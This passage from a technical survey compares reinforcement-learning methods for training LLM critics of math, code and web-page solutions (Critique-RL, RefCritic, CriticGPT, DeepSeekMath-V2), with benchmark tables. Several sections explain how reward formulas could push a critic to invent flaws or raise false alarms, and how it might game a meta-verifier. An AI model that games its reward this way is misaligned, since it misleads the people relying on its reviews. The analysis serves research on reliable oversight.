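The comparison on MATH with 7B models includes several other ways of training a critic. STaR repeatedly fine-tunes the critic on its own critiques that led to correct revisions. Retroformer uses only revision rewards, with PPO, and CTRL uses the same rewards with GRPO. Xie and colleagues developed CTRL for code, but the comparison applies it to mathematics.

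| Critic training | Solved after revision | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.74% | – |
| Warm start only | 51.84% | 67.59% |
| STaR | 54.06% | 69.71% |
| Retroformer | 52.34% | 68.03% |
| CTRL's method | 53.86% | 71.42% |
| Critique-RL | 58.40% | 85.20% |

Nearly half of Critique-RL's 12.7-point gain over the actor alone comes from the warm start. After the warm start, reinforcement learning added 2.0 points with CTRL's method and 6.6 with Critique-RL's. The two methods that used only a revision reward did no better than STaR, which just imitates successful critiques.

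Critique-RL also led on the other two datasets used in training. On GSM8K it solved 87.7% of problems after revision, compared with 81.4% for CTRL's method. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it led by only 65.7% to 65.0%, a difference of two problems out of the 254 in the test set.

Better verdicts don't fully explain Critique-RL's lead over CTRL on MATH. When Xi and colleagues gave every system perfect verdicts, CTRL's method rose to 57.6% and Critique-RL to 63.1%, which widened the gap slightly. Learning to judge solutions seems to have improved the advice too. This is plausible because a critic that doesn't notice an error can't give useful advice about it, even when the actor knows from another source that the answer is wrong.

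The Critique-RL paper also compares using a separate critic with training only the actor. Training the 7B actor directly to solve MATH problems gave 49.8% accuracy. Taking the most common of three answers from that actor raised this to 52.4%, using about as many model outputs as an answer, a critique and a revision. SCoRe, which trains the actor to correct its own work, reached 56.5%. Critique-RL beat SCoRe, the strongest of these alternatives, by only about two points, although its own actor had no reinforcement learning.

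### How much the order of the rewards matters

The ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, use the 3B model.

| Version | MATH: solved | MATH: verdicts | AQuA: solved | AQuA: verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Both rewards from the start | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Stage one only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Stage two without verdict reward or penalty | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
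| Improvement reward in stage two | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
| Correction reward in stage two | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

The improvement reward gives a rough measure of the noise in these results. If each RLOO group contains only critiques of the same solution, this reward gives the same advantages as the plain reward, so any difference between the first and fifth rows is due to chance. The difference is 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 points (seven problems) on AQuA.

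The paper's sensitivity tests on GSM8K suggest similar noise. Changing $\beta_1$ from 0.90 to 0.92 lowered the share of problems solved from 75.9% to 74.7%, although such a small change should make almost no difference.

The evidence for giving the rewards in sequence is thin. Using both rewards from the start lowered scores by 1.0 point on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA, and the paper doesn't report whether this version trained for as many steps as the full method.

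The case for including a verdict reward is stronger. Training with both rewards from the start gave a verdict accuracy of 79.7% on MATH, compared with 69.3% for CTRL's method at the same model size. Verdicts also became less accurate when the verdict reward and the penalty were dropped in stage two, most clearly on AQuA, where accuracy fell from 68.2% after stage one to 61.6%.

### RefCritic's warm start and its misleading verdict accuracy

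RefCritic approached the same problem from the opposite starting point, a critic that gave apparently accurate verdicts but didn't help the actor. It used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the actor and trained a copy of it as the critic. For the warm start, it collected about 10,000 critiques from a larger reasoning model, removing those with wrong verdicts and those that risked giving away the answer.

They then tested the critic on AIME25, the 2025 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The warm start raised verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the actor solved only 15.0% of the problems with the critiques, compared with 14.4% without them.

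*RefCritic* attributes this to shallow critiques, which averaged fewer than 500 tokens. Many reached the correct verdict through faulty reasoning, and their advice was often vague or just restated the problem.

Another, simpler reason to distrust the 80.6% is that the actor gets about 86% of its AIME25 solutions wrong. If the test used solutions in that proportion, a critic that called every solution wrong would have scored about 86%.

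### RefCritic's reward

RefCritic gives the critic a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. If the solution is wrong and the critic says so, the actor also writes eight revisions, and RefCritic adds the fraction that are correct, multiplied by a weight λ, to the reward. Averaging over eight revisions makes this reward much less noisy than CTRL's, which depends on a single revision. But it takes a lot of computation, because GRPO compares eight critiques of each solution, so the actor may have to write 64 revisions per solution. To save computation, RefCritic first trains the critic for 600 steps with only the verdict reward (λ = 0), then for 300 steps with λ = 1.

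The combined reward favours calling solutions wrong. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the formula. Let p again be the critic's probability that the solution is wrong, and let h be the share of revisions that would succeed. Calling the solution wrong earns p(1 + λh) on average, while calling it right earns 1 − p. Calling it wrong therefore pays when

$$p>\frac{1}{2+\lambda h}$$

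With λ = 1 and a 50% chance of repair, the cutoff is 1/2.5, or 40%. It falls to 33% if every revision would succeed and rises to about 48% if only one in ten would. The combined reward therefore encourages false alarms most on problems that the actor can easily fix.

GRPO probably removes most of this tilt in practice. When the solution is wrong, critiques that flag it earn 1 + h and critiques that approve it earn 0. If h is the same for every critique that flags it, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + h, and the advantages are the same as for a verdict reward alone. If h differs between critiques, the advantages still reflect those differences, and the critic learns from them which advice works. The tilt would persist with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

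### What the revision reward added

The team trained a second critic from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which also served as the critic's actor. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after one round of critique and revision. AIME24 is the 2024 edition of the same competition.

| Actor and critic training | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no critic | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
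| Warm start | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, trained longer | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Both rewards from the start | 19.5 | 21.4 | 54.3 |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |
| Reasoning model, no critic | 49.1 | 67.6 | 77.7 |
| Warm start | 51.3 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Verdict reward | 55.1 | 73.5 | 80.4 |
| Verdict reward, then both | 56.3 | 72.8 | 80.3 |

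For the Qwen model, the verdict reward raised the AIME25 score from 15.0% to 18.5%, and the second phase raised it to 21.2%. Continuing with the verdict reward alone raised it to 19.6%, so 1.1 of the second phase's 2.7 points could have come from longer training. The revision reward seems to have added 1.6 points on AIME25, 1.3 on AIME24 and 2.1 on OlympiadBench. The OlympiadBench figure is the most reliable, because each AIME set has only 30 problems and 1.6 points is about half a problem.

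For the reasoning model, the second phase added 1.2 points on AIME25 but lowered scores by 0.7 on AIME24 and 0.1 on OlympiadBench, so the revision reward brought no clear benefit. Perhaps a model that already checks its work at length can fix a wrong answer without much advice once it knows the answer is wrong.

The verdict is useful to that model. When the model attempted each AIME25 problem 64 times, its most common answer was right for 62.0% of problems. Discarding the solutions that RefCritic judged wrong and taking the most common remaining answer raised this to 68.1%. Filtering with the critic trained only with the verdict reward raised it to 67.1%.

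During reinforcement learning, the Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. The actor receives only the final feedback, but a critic that reasons this long may work out the correct answer and pass on strong hints. The instructions forbid revealing the answer, and the team filtered the warm-start examples for leaks, but the paper doesn't describe a check for leaks during reinforcement learning. It also doesn't compare RefCritic with an actor that uses the same number of extra tokens on the problem itself.

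### Locating errors without step labels

Without step labels, RefCritic's training made both models better at locating errors. The Qwen model's ProcessBench average rose from 49.7 to 68.0, and the reasoning model's rose from 68.8 to 77.1. Because RefCritic writes its critiques in ordinary prose, another language model read each one and extracted the number of the step identified as wrong. The extracting model saw the solution and the critique but not the problem, which made finding errors on its own harder.

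The verdict reward may account for all of this improvement, as it did for the critic that Fan and colleagues trained. The paper gives no ProcessBench scores for the critics trained only on verdicts, so it doesn't show whether rewarding useful advice also helps. As with DeepCritic, starting from a reasoning model mattered as much as critic training, because the untrained reasoning model scored slightly higher than the trained Qwen critic.

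### Staged rewards for web pages

The usual alternative to staging is to add the rewards together. Xu and colleagues do this for ProCrit in a single stage of reinforcement learning that rewards accurate scores and useful feedback. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. Its system, WebLoop, trains one model to write interactive web pages, criticise them and revise them. Automated browser tests check whether each page does what the task requires, but the critic receives only the requirements and the page's code.

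The judging reward is the share of failed requirements that the critic identifies plus the share of satisfied ones that it approves, minus 1. A critic that approves everything or flags everything therefore gets 0 on a page with both failed and satisfied requirements. The helping reward is the average test score of three revised pages minus the score of the original. WebLoop uses the judging reward alone for 15 updates, then the helping reward plus 0.2 times the judging reward.

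Judging still has a large effect on the combined reward in the second stage. A task has between five and six explicit requirements on average. If a page fails two of them, a critic that catches one more failure raises its judging reward by 0.5 and its combined reward by 0.1. The revised pages would have to score ten percentage points higher on average for the helping reward to add as much.

The team trained Qwen3.5-9B with four versions of the critic's reward. They also trained a version of the model that revised its pages without any critique. The scores, each out of 100, come from two benchmarks of working web pages.

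| Critic's reward | WebRise: first draft | WebRise: revised | WebGen-Bench: first draft | WebGen-Bench: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging only | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Helping only | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| Judging first, then both | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| No critique | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |

The staged reward gave the best revised pages on both benchmarks, with a lead over the mixed reward of 2.0 points on WebRise and 5.7 on WebGen-Bench. Meng and colleagues conclude that a critic should learn reliable diagnosis before it learns from the results of its advice. (They also tried training the page writer first and the other two roles afterwards, which did worse than training all three together. That is a different kind of staging.)

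However, the model trained with the staged reward already had almost all of its lead in its first drafts, which it writes before any critique. Those drafts scored 1.8 points higher on WebRise and 5.1 higher on WebGen-Bench. Revision then improved its pages only slightly more than it improved those of the model trained with the mixed reward. Since one set of parameters handles all three roles, learning to diagnose faulty pages may have taught the model to write better ones. That would be a benefit of staging, but it isn't evidence of better advice, and a system with a separate critic and an unchanged actor couldn't gain from it.

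The team also tried that separate arrangement, using Critique-RL's method to train only the critic. The revised pages scored 33.8 on WebRise and 28.5 on WebGen-Bench. Without reinforcement learning, the same 9B model scored 32.8 and 31.1 when it criticised and revised its own pages.

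## Rewarding the explanation itself

A critic can correctly judge a proof to be flawed, blame a sound step, and still receive the full verdict reward. Location and revision rewards leave similar gaps because neither depends on whether the explanation is true. Invented flaws do the most harm in proofs, where a reader often has little except the critic's explanation to rely on. OpenAI's early solution was to ask people which critiques they preferred. DeepSeek later trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws exist.

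### CriticGPT and human preferences

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a code critic from the GPT-4 family. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The team asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one based on their own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it contained trivial or invented complaints, and how good it was overall. The team trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used PPO to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

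The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to check. Two contractors comparing critiques of ordinary low-rated answers often disagreed about which critique was better, but they agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on programs without planted bugs did far worse at finding bugs.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons on programs with ChatGPT's own bugs. McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who read its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers called flawless. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only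 answers that the critic had flagged, and the reviewers had just read an argument against them.

The team found a trade-off between catching bugs and inventing them. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more trivial and invented ones. To control this balance, the system generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

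where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a setting. A higher λ selects longer critiques, which miss less and invent more. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would help human raters most. Contractors working alone invented far fewer problems than the models did. Contractors who edited a CriticGPT draft fell in between, and their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's.

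Human preferences can reward true explanations only as far as people can recognise them. A rater can check whether a critique found a planted bug, but has to judge the critique's other claims unaided, and an invented problem can be convincing. This limit appeared when contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two competition programs was correct without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly improve their choices.

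### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards real flaws

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes and checks mathematical proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scores 0.

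The critic reads a proof, writes an analysis of any flaws and predicts the score. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the critic's, the score reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A format reward multiplies this reward by 1 if the output contains an analysis and a score in the required form, and by 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues noticed that the critic could earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score, even if it invented the flaw it described.

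The distance formula can even encourage a critic to invent flaws. Suppose a critic assigns a proof a 40% chance of being perfect, a 40% chance of being fatally flawed and a 20% chance of having a minor error. Predicting 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average, but predicting 0.5 earns 0.6. To justify a score of 0.5, the critic has to report a small flaw whether or not it has found one.

To prevent this, experts graded the critic's analyses as well as the proofs. Shao and colleagues then trained a meta-verifier by reinforcement learning to predict those grades, again with format and distance rewards. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the critic's analysis, and follows these rules:

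- It gives 0 if every flaw in the analysis is invalid.
- It gives 0.5 if some of the flaws are valid and others aren't. It also gives 0.5 if there are no invalid flaws but the analysis contains inaccurate statements or its score doesn't fit its findings.
- It gives 1 in all other cases.

A reported flaw is valid only if it exists and the analysis describes it accurately. The critic's new reward is the product

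$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

An invented example is a faulty proof that n⁵ − n is always divisible by 30. The proof's first step, factoring the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1), is correct. So is the second, that three consecutive numbers include a multiple of 2 and a multiple of 3. The third step, that they also include a multiple of 5, is false for 1, 2 and 3. The table shows what different analyses in the right format would earn if the expert scored the proof 0.

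| What the analysis reports | Predicted score | Old reward | Meta-verifier's grade | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim about 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A mistake in the factoring | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The false claim about 5, as a minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

GRPO would have reinforced the first three analyses equally under the old reward, but the new reward gives a higher score to the one that reports only the real flaw.

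The last row shows that the meta-verifier doesn't penalise missed flaws. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that finds nothing wrong, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score reward penalises missed flaws, and it does so weakly when the error is minor. If the expert's score is 0.5, a critic that approves the proof still receives half the reward, while one that predicts 0.5 and invents a reason receives none. A critic that detects signs of a small flaw but can't locate it therefore earns more by approving the proof. In CriticGPT's trade-off, this favours raising fewer false alarms over catching more flaws.

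### What the improvement in analysis quality means

With the new reward, the average grade of the critic's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The unchanged accuracy is reassuring because the critic could have raised its grades by reporting fewer flaws, which would probably have made its scores less accurate.

However, the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also gave these grades. Training pushes the critic towards whatever the meta-verifier accepts, so the average would rise even if the critic had only learned to describe invented flaws more convincingly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents this problem in a related setting, where gains measured by weak training judges didn't carry over to an independent panel. Shao and colleagues could have settled this by having their experts grade analyses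 from before and after the change without knowing which was which, but they report no such test.

The averages may also overstate the critic's performance on flawed proofs, because an analysis that reports no flaws and predicts a score of 1 normally gets full marks. If half of the analyses were like this, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92. The actual share isn't public.

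### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the system's proofs improve, their errors become harder to find, and experts need longer to score them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the scoring:

1. The critic writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m independent checks, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm it.
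3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis yields a valid flaw, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Unlike Monte Carlo labels, these labels don't require a known final answer, so they work for proofs.

The settings n, m and k control different mistakes. Suppose a single analysis has a 10% chance of finding a subtle error. With n = 16 independent analyses, the chance that at least one finds it is 81%, and with n = 64 it is almost 100%. But more analyses produce more false alarms. Suppose four of 16 analyses of a sound proof report an invented flaw and give the same score, and each check by the meta-verifier is right 80% of the time. With m = 5 checks, a majority wrongly confirms each false alarm about 6% of the time. The sound proof would then be mislabeled 21% of the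 time with k = 1, but only about 2% with k = 2. Shao and colleagues don't publish the values they used for n, m and k.

These calculations assume that the attempts fail independently. If every analysis misses an error, the proof gets a label of 1, and training will then reward the critic for approving the same error in future.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The team says its quality checks showed good agreement with experts but gives no figures. It also doesn't separate the benefit of the meta-verifier from the benefit of simply repeating the analysis.

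Rahman and colleagues provide some evidence on that last point from their work on step labels. They took a majority vote on whether a whole solution was right, then had the same untrained checker criticise and revise the chosen analysis. For models that output only step labels, the revision raised the ProcessBench score from 66.6 to 66.9. For models that also wrote explanations, it lowered the score from 65.0 to 63.7. Most of the benefit came from voting over repeated attempts, although a checker trained to assess reported flaws could be more useful.

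### Is a reported flaw easier to check than to find?

Shao and colleagues justify the method by arguing that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn to check. This is plausible. A critic has to examine every claim to find the error in the divisibility proof, but a meta-verifier only has to try n = 2 to check the report. However, *DeepSeekMath-V2* includes no experiment comparing the two tasks.

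*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests further reasons, based on experiments in which people judged critiques of critiques. An earlier critique gives the next reader a structure to work from and turns an absolute judgment into a comparison, which people tend to find easier. Results were less encouraging in the experiments with models alone, and the paper recommends training models to identify critical errors instead of merely combining earlier judgments.

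Some reported flaws are as hard to check as to find. A critic may say that a lemma is false without giving a counterexample, so the meta-verifier has to search for one. Others are real flaws only if the proof needed more detail. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 94 of the 95 mistakes GPT-5.5 made when rejecting valid proofs came from being too strict, often because it treated a conventional omission as a substantive error. To judge such flaws, a meta-verifier must apply the right standard of rigour as well as understand the mathematics.

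### What the contest proofs add

Mathematicians scored DeepSeek's final contest proofs, so the results don't depend on the meta-verifier's grades. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

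By then, a single model was both the actor and the critic. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem, checked each one 64 times, and used the resulting analyses to revise the best proofs. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. The proofs that experts marked as complete had passed all 64 checks. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

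This honesty about failed proofs was also a goal of training. The actor followed each proof with an analysis of its own work, and its reward was

$$0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,(R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}})$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the critic's score for the proof and the other two terms apply to the self-analysis. An actor that writes a fatally flawed proof and accurately explains the flaw earns 0.24. If it claims that the proof is complete, it earns 0.

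The contest results are good evidence that the critic's judgments helped to produce and select correct proofs. They are weaker evidence about its explanations, because the experts graded the proofs rather than the analyses, and only for 24 problems. Shao and colleagues also didn't run the same search with a critic trained on the score reward alone, so nobody knows how much the meta-verifier contributed.

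### Direct tests in 2026

Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge university-level proofs, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with a reward that also depended on the explanation. DeepSeek's work lacks this comparison. The table shows the percentage of valid proofs each version accepted and the percentage of invalid proofs it rejected, on 94 held-out proofs.

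| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Verdict and explanation reward | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |

Rewarding the explanation helped the critic reject more invalid proofs without rejecting more valid ones. The measurement is independent of the reward model because it compares the critic's verdicts with those of experts. But the set is so small that the 4.8-point gain amounts to fewer than five proofs. Adding more labelled proofs, including 1,200 valid ones, later raised the harmonic mean by another ten points.

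Their meta-verifier has an easier task than DeepSeek's because it is given an expert's full analysis of the same proof, including the location of the first fatal error, and grades how well the critic's output matches that analysis. With this help it agrees with human graders 96.7% of the time, but an expert has to analyse every training proof.

Two teams ran similar experiments on judge models that read a pair of answers, explain their strengths and weaknesses, and choose the better one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the human annotators' reasons also appeared in the model's explanation. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how often the model gave the wrong reasons for a correct choice.

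| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward | Verdict and explanation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons matched, general tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Human reasons matched, creative writing (Wang and colleagues) | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Right choice, wrong reasons, 14B model (Lai and colleagues) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Right choice, wrong reasons, 8B model (Lai and colleagues) | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |

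In three of the four rows, training on verdicts alone made the explanations worse. Wang and colleagues found that their verdict-trained model praised the winning answer without comparing it to the other in 62% of its reasons, up from 18% before training. This almost never happened when the explanation also affected the reward. Judges trained with the explanation reward also chose the better answer more often, by four to six points on average across two benchmarks.

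Wang and colleagues used a small Qwen model to match reasons during training and DeepSeek-R1 to measure the results, so the improvement doesn't depend only on one model's judgments. The evidence from Lai and colleagues is weaker on this point because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for both training and testing and also graded the test.

Neither team rewarded a good explanation if the verdict was wrong, which is similar to how DeepSeek's product of rewards works. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the explanation, the model made choices that contradicted its own reasons.

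Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained critics to judge whether an image matches a description. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, they argue that when the rewards are multiplied, a critic that wrongly approves an image gets no feedback about where the fault was. They therefore split the work into two tasks, one for the verdict and one for marking the fault with a box. This raised accuracy from 66.1% to 66.8% for one model and from 67.1% to 68.0% for another.

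The boxes also removed the need for a model to judge explanations. A rule compared each box with the correct one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Critics trained this way judged images as accurately as critics trained with a language model grading their written explanations. In mathematics, the nearest equivalent to a box is the number of the faulty step, which a rule can also check but which doesn't include the reason the step is wrong.

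### Who checks the meta-verifier?

DeepSeek relies on experts, at least at the start, since it trained the meta-verifier on their grades. But the experts graded analyses from the first version of the critic. Later versions learned to satisfy the meta-verifier and may make different mistakes. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the meta-verifier agrees with experts on those later analyses.

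The checks also become less independent as training continues. The critic learns to do the meta-verifier's job as well as its own, and the actor starts from the critic's parameters. From the second round, the critic starts from a model that combines both sets of skills. If one of them can't recognise an error, the others may therefore miss it too.

A similar system shows that this can happen. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write and check proofs. One version learned from a large set of examples, including 52,016 of meta-verification. Another learned to write proofs through reinforcement learning, using most of DeepSeek's reward design but not the self-analysis term. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Official graders gave its proofs of problems 3 and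 6 only one point each. Both the system's own checks and a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 had given higher scores, though only by about two points in total.

The team also examined 300 proofs from its development problems, using the jury's grades as the standard. Its rule accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were favourable, eight from each of two versions of Nemotron. This accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 favourable judgments would have accepted 17% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 59% of the correct ones.

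Even the strict rule accepted one proof that the jury scored 0 out of 7. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproves its conclusion. Three versions of Nemotron had each judged it eight times and given it full marks every time. A meta-verifier that follows DeepSeek's rules wouldn't have helped, because it checks only the flaws that a critic reports.

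## Whether trained critics work on new problems, new models and new fields

Once deployed, critics will review work that differs from their training data. The problems may be new, a different actor may have written the solutions, or the field may be different, such as biology instead of mathematics. A critic can cope with one of these changes and fail at another. Most tests measure how many tasks the actor solves after reading the critique, or how well the critic picks among finished answers, and both can improve without the critic finding a faulty step.

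### New problems for the same actor

Xi and colleagues trained Critique-RL on GSM8K, MATH and AQuA, then tested it on two datasets it had not seen. SVAMP consists of short arithmetic word problems, much like those in GSM8K. TheoremQA has 800 university-level questions that require applying a theorem, many from mathematics and some from physics, engineering and finance. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 7B models.

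| Critic training | SVAMP | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 80.3 | 19.4 |
| Warm start only | 83.0 | 20.5 |
| CTRL's method | 85.1 | 21.1 |
| Critique-RL | 89.7 | 21.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 5.70 points on out-of-domain tasks is the average of two very different gains, 9.4 points on SVAMP and 2.0 on TheoremQA. The SVAMP gain is close to the 12.1 points that the same critic added on GSM8K, which suggests that the critic works nearly as well on new problems of a familiar kind. The TheoremQA gain is 16 questions, and reinforcement learning added only about seven of them beyond the warm start. The 3B critic shows the same pattern, with gains of 7.6 points on SVAMP and 1.7 on TheoremQA.

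The actor had room to improve on TheoremQA. Without a critic, it answered 39.8% of the questions correctly at least once in ten attempts, about twice its single-attempt score. A critic that recognised wrong answers and guided the actor toward better ones could have raised the score by much more than two points.

Xi and colleagues also applied their method to summaries of news articles, but they trained a new critic for this task on 5,000 articles, with a reward model scoring the summaries. The critic's quality ratings moved closer to the reward model's, with the average error falling from 2.77 to 0.98. This shows that the method works outside mathematics, but not whether a critic trained on mathematics can judge a summary.

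### New actors

The same paper pairs the 7B critic with two stronger actors that were not used in its training: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model ten times the critic's size. MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH, so testing on it changes only the actor, while testing on TheoremQA changes both the actor and the problems. The last column shows the verdict accuracy of a critic that gives every solution the same verdict, whichever is more often right.

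| Actor and test | Solved alone | Solved with critic | Verdict accuracy | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-based 7B, MATH-500 | 84.6 | 86.6 | 93.0 | 84.6 |
| R1-based 7B, TheoremQA | 21.6 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 79.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, TheoremQA | 21.4 | 23.5 | 46.6 | 78.6 |

On MATH-500, the critic does clearly better than giving every solution the same verdict for both actors, so its ability to judge solutions carried over to new actors. On TheoremQA, it would have done far better by calling every solution wrong. If it accepted every correct solution by the R1-based model, it flagged only 38% of the wrong ones. The actors are the same in both tests, so the new problems must have caused most of the decline.

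Xi and colleagues stress that 51.1% is more than double the accuracy of their other critics, but those critics score between 21% and 24%, about what they would get by approving everything.

This also changes how to read the table's largest gain, the R1-based actor's 8.8 points on TheoremQA. The actor still improved by 7.4 points with a critic trained by CTRL's method, whose verdict accuracy was 21.3%. That critic approves nearly everything, so it can't be finding many errors, and most of the gain probably comes from the second attempt itself. The R1-based actor's first-attempt score is also barely above that of the much weaker 7B actor in the first table. Perhaps many of its first answers were cut off or badly formatted, and a second attempt fixed that.

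The 72B actor gained only 1.2 and 2.1 points, but it gained just 0.1 and 0.3 with the critic that had only been warm-started, so here the small gains do seem to come from reinforcement learning. DeepCritic's 7B critic can also help a 72B actor.

RefCritic's 14B critic also filtered the votes of stronger models on AIME25 by discarding solutions it judged wrong. For QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, this filtering scored 1.5 points higher than an ordinary majority vote over 32 solutions and 1.1 points higher than a vote filtered by QwQ's own judgments, according to *RefCritic*. Each lead is less than half a problem, and the test measures only the critic's verdicts, because no actor revised its solutions.

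### A code critic with a different programmer

Xie and colleagues also gave CTRL's critiques to a different actor, GPT-4o, which solves far more of the hard problems than the original actor, Qwen2.5-Coder. The table shows the percentage of problems GPT-4o solved.

| Source of the critique | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder, one round | 20.24 | 35.36 | 76.67 |
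| GPT-4o itself, one round | 20.97 | 34.82 | 77.41 |
| CTRL, one round | 23.03 | 33.39 | 77.83 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder, five rounds | 19.52 | 35.54 | 76.08 |
| CTRL, five rounds | 25.45 | 34.11 | 77.94 |

On CodeContests, CTRL transfers well to GPT-4o. Five rounds of its critiques added 4.8 points, or eight of the 165 problems, while five rounds of critiques from the untrained model or from GPT-4o itself added nothing. One round adds less with GPT-4o (2.4 points) than with the original actor (3.9), mostly because GPT-4o starts with more than twice as many correct programs that a revision can break. The rates of repair and breakage barely changed. CTRL's critiques repaired 6% of the wrong programs and broke 12% of the correct ones with GPT-4o, compared with 5% and 11% with the original actor.

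The result on LiveCodeBench was the opposite. Training the critic raised the one-round score from 32.1% to 33.2% with the original actor, but lowered it from 35.4% to 33.4% with GPT-4o as the actor. The trained critic's advice repaired 2.1% of all programs, compared with 3.9% for the untrained model's advice, and it also broke slightly more programs. The percentages imply a test set of only 112 problems, so the two-point drop is about two problems per run, averaged over five runs. This is weak evidence that training hurt, but it doesn't support a claim that the critic helps stronger actors in general. On MBPP+, the critic made no practical difference.

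### Why a critic can go stale

Because a revision reward depends on one particular actor, training favours the feedback that most improves that actor's revisions. A critic trained this way can fail when the actor changes, as in this invented example. Suppose programs fail either because they use the wrong method or because of a small error at the edges of the input range. Advice to rewrite the program repairs 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, while advice to check the edges repairs 5% of the first and 40% of the second. The table shows the share of failed programs that would be repaired with each kind of critic.

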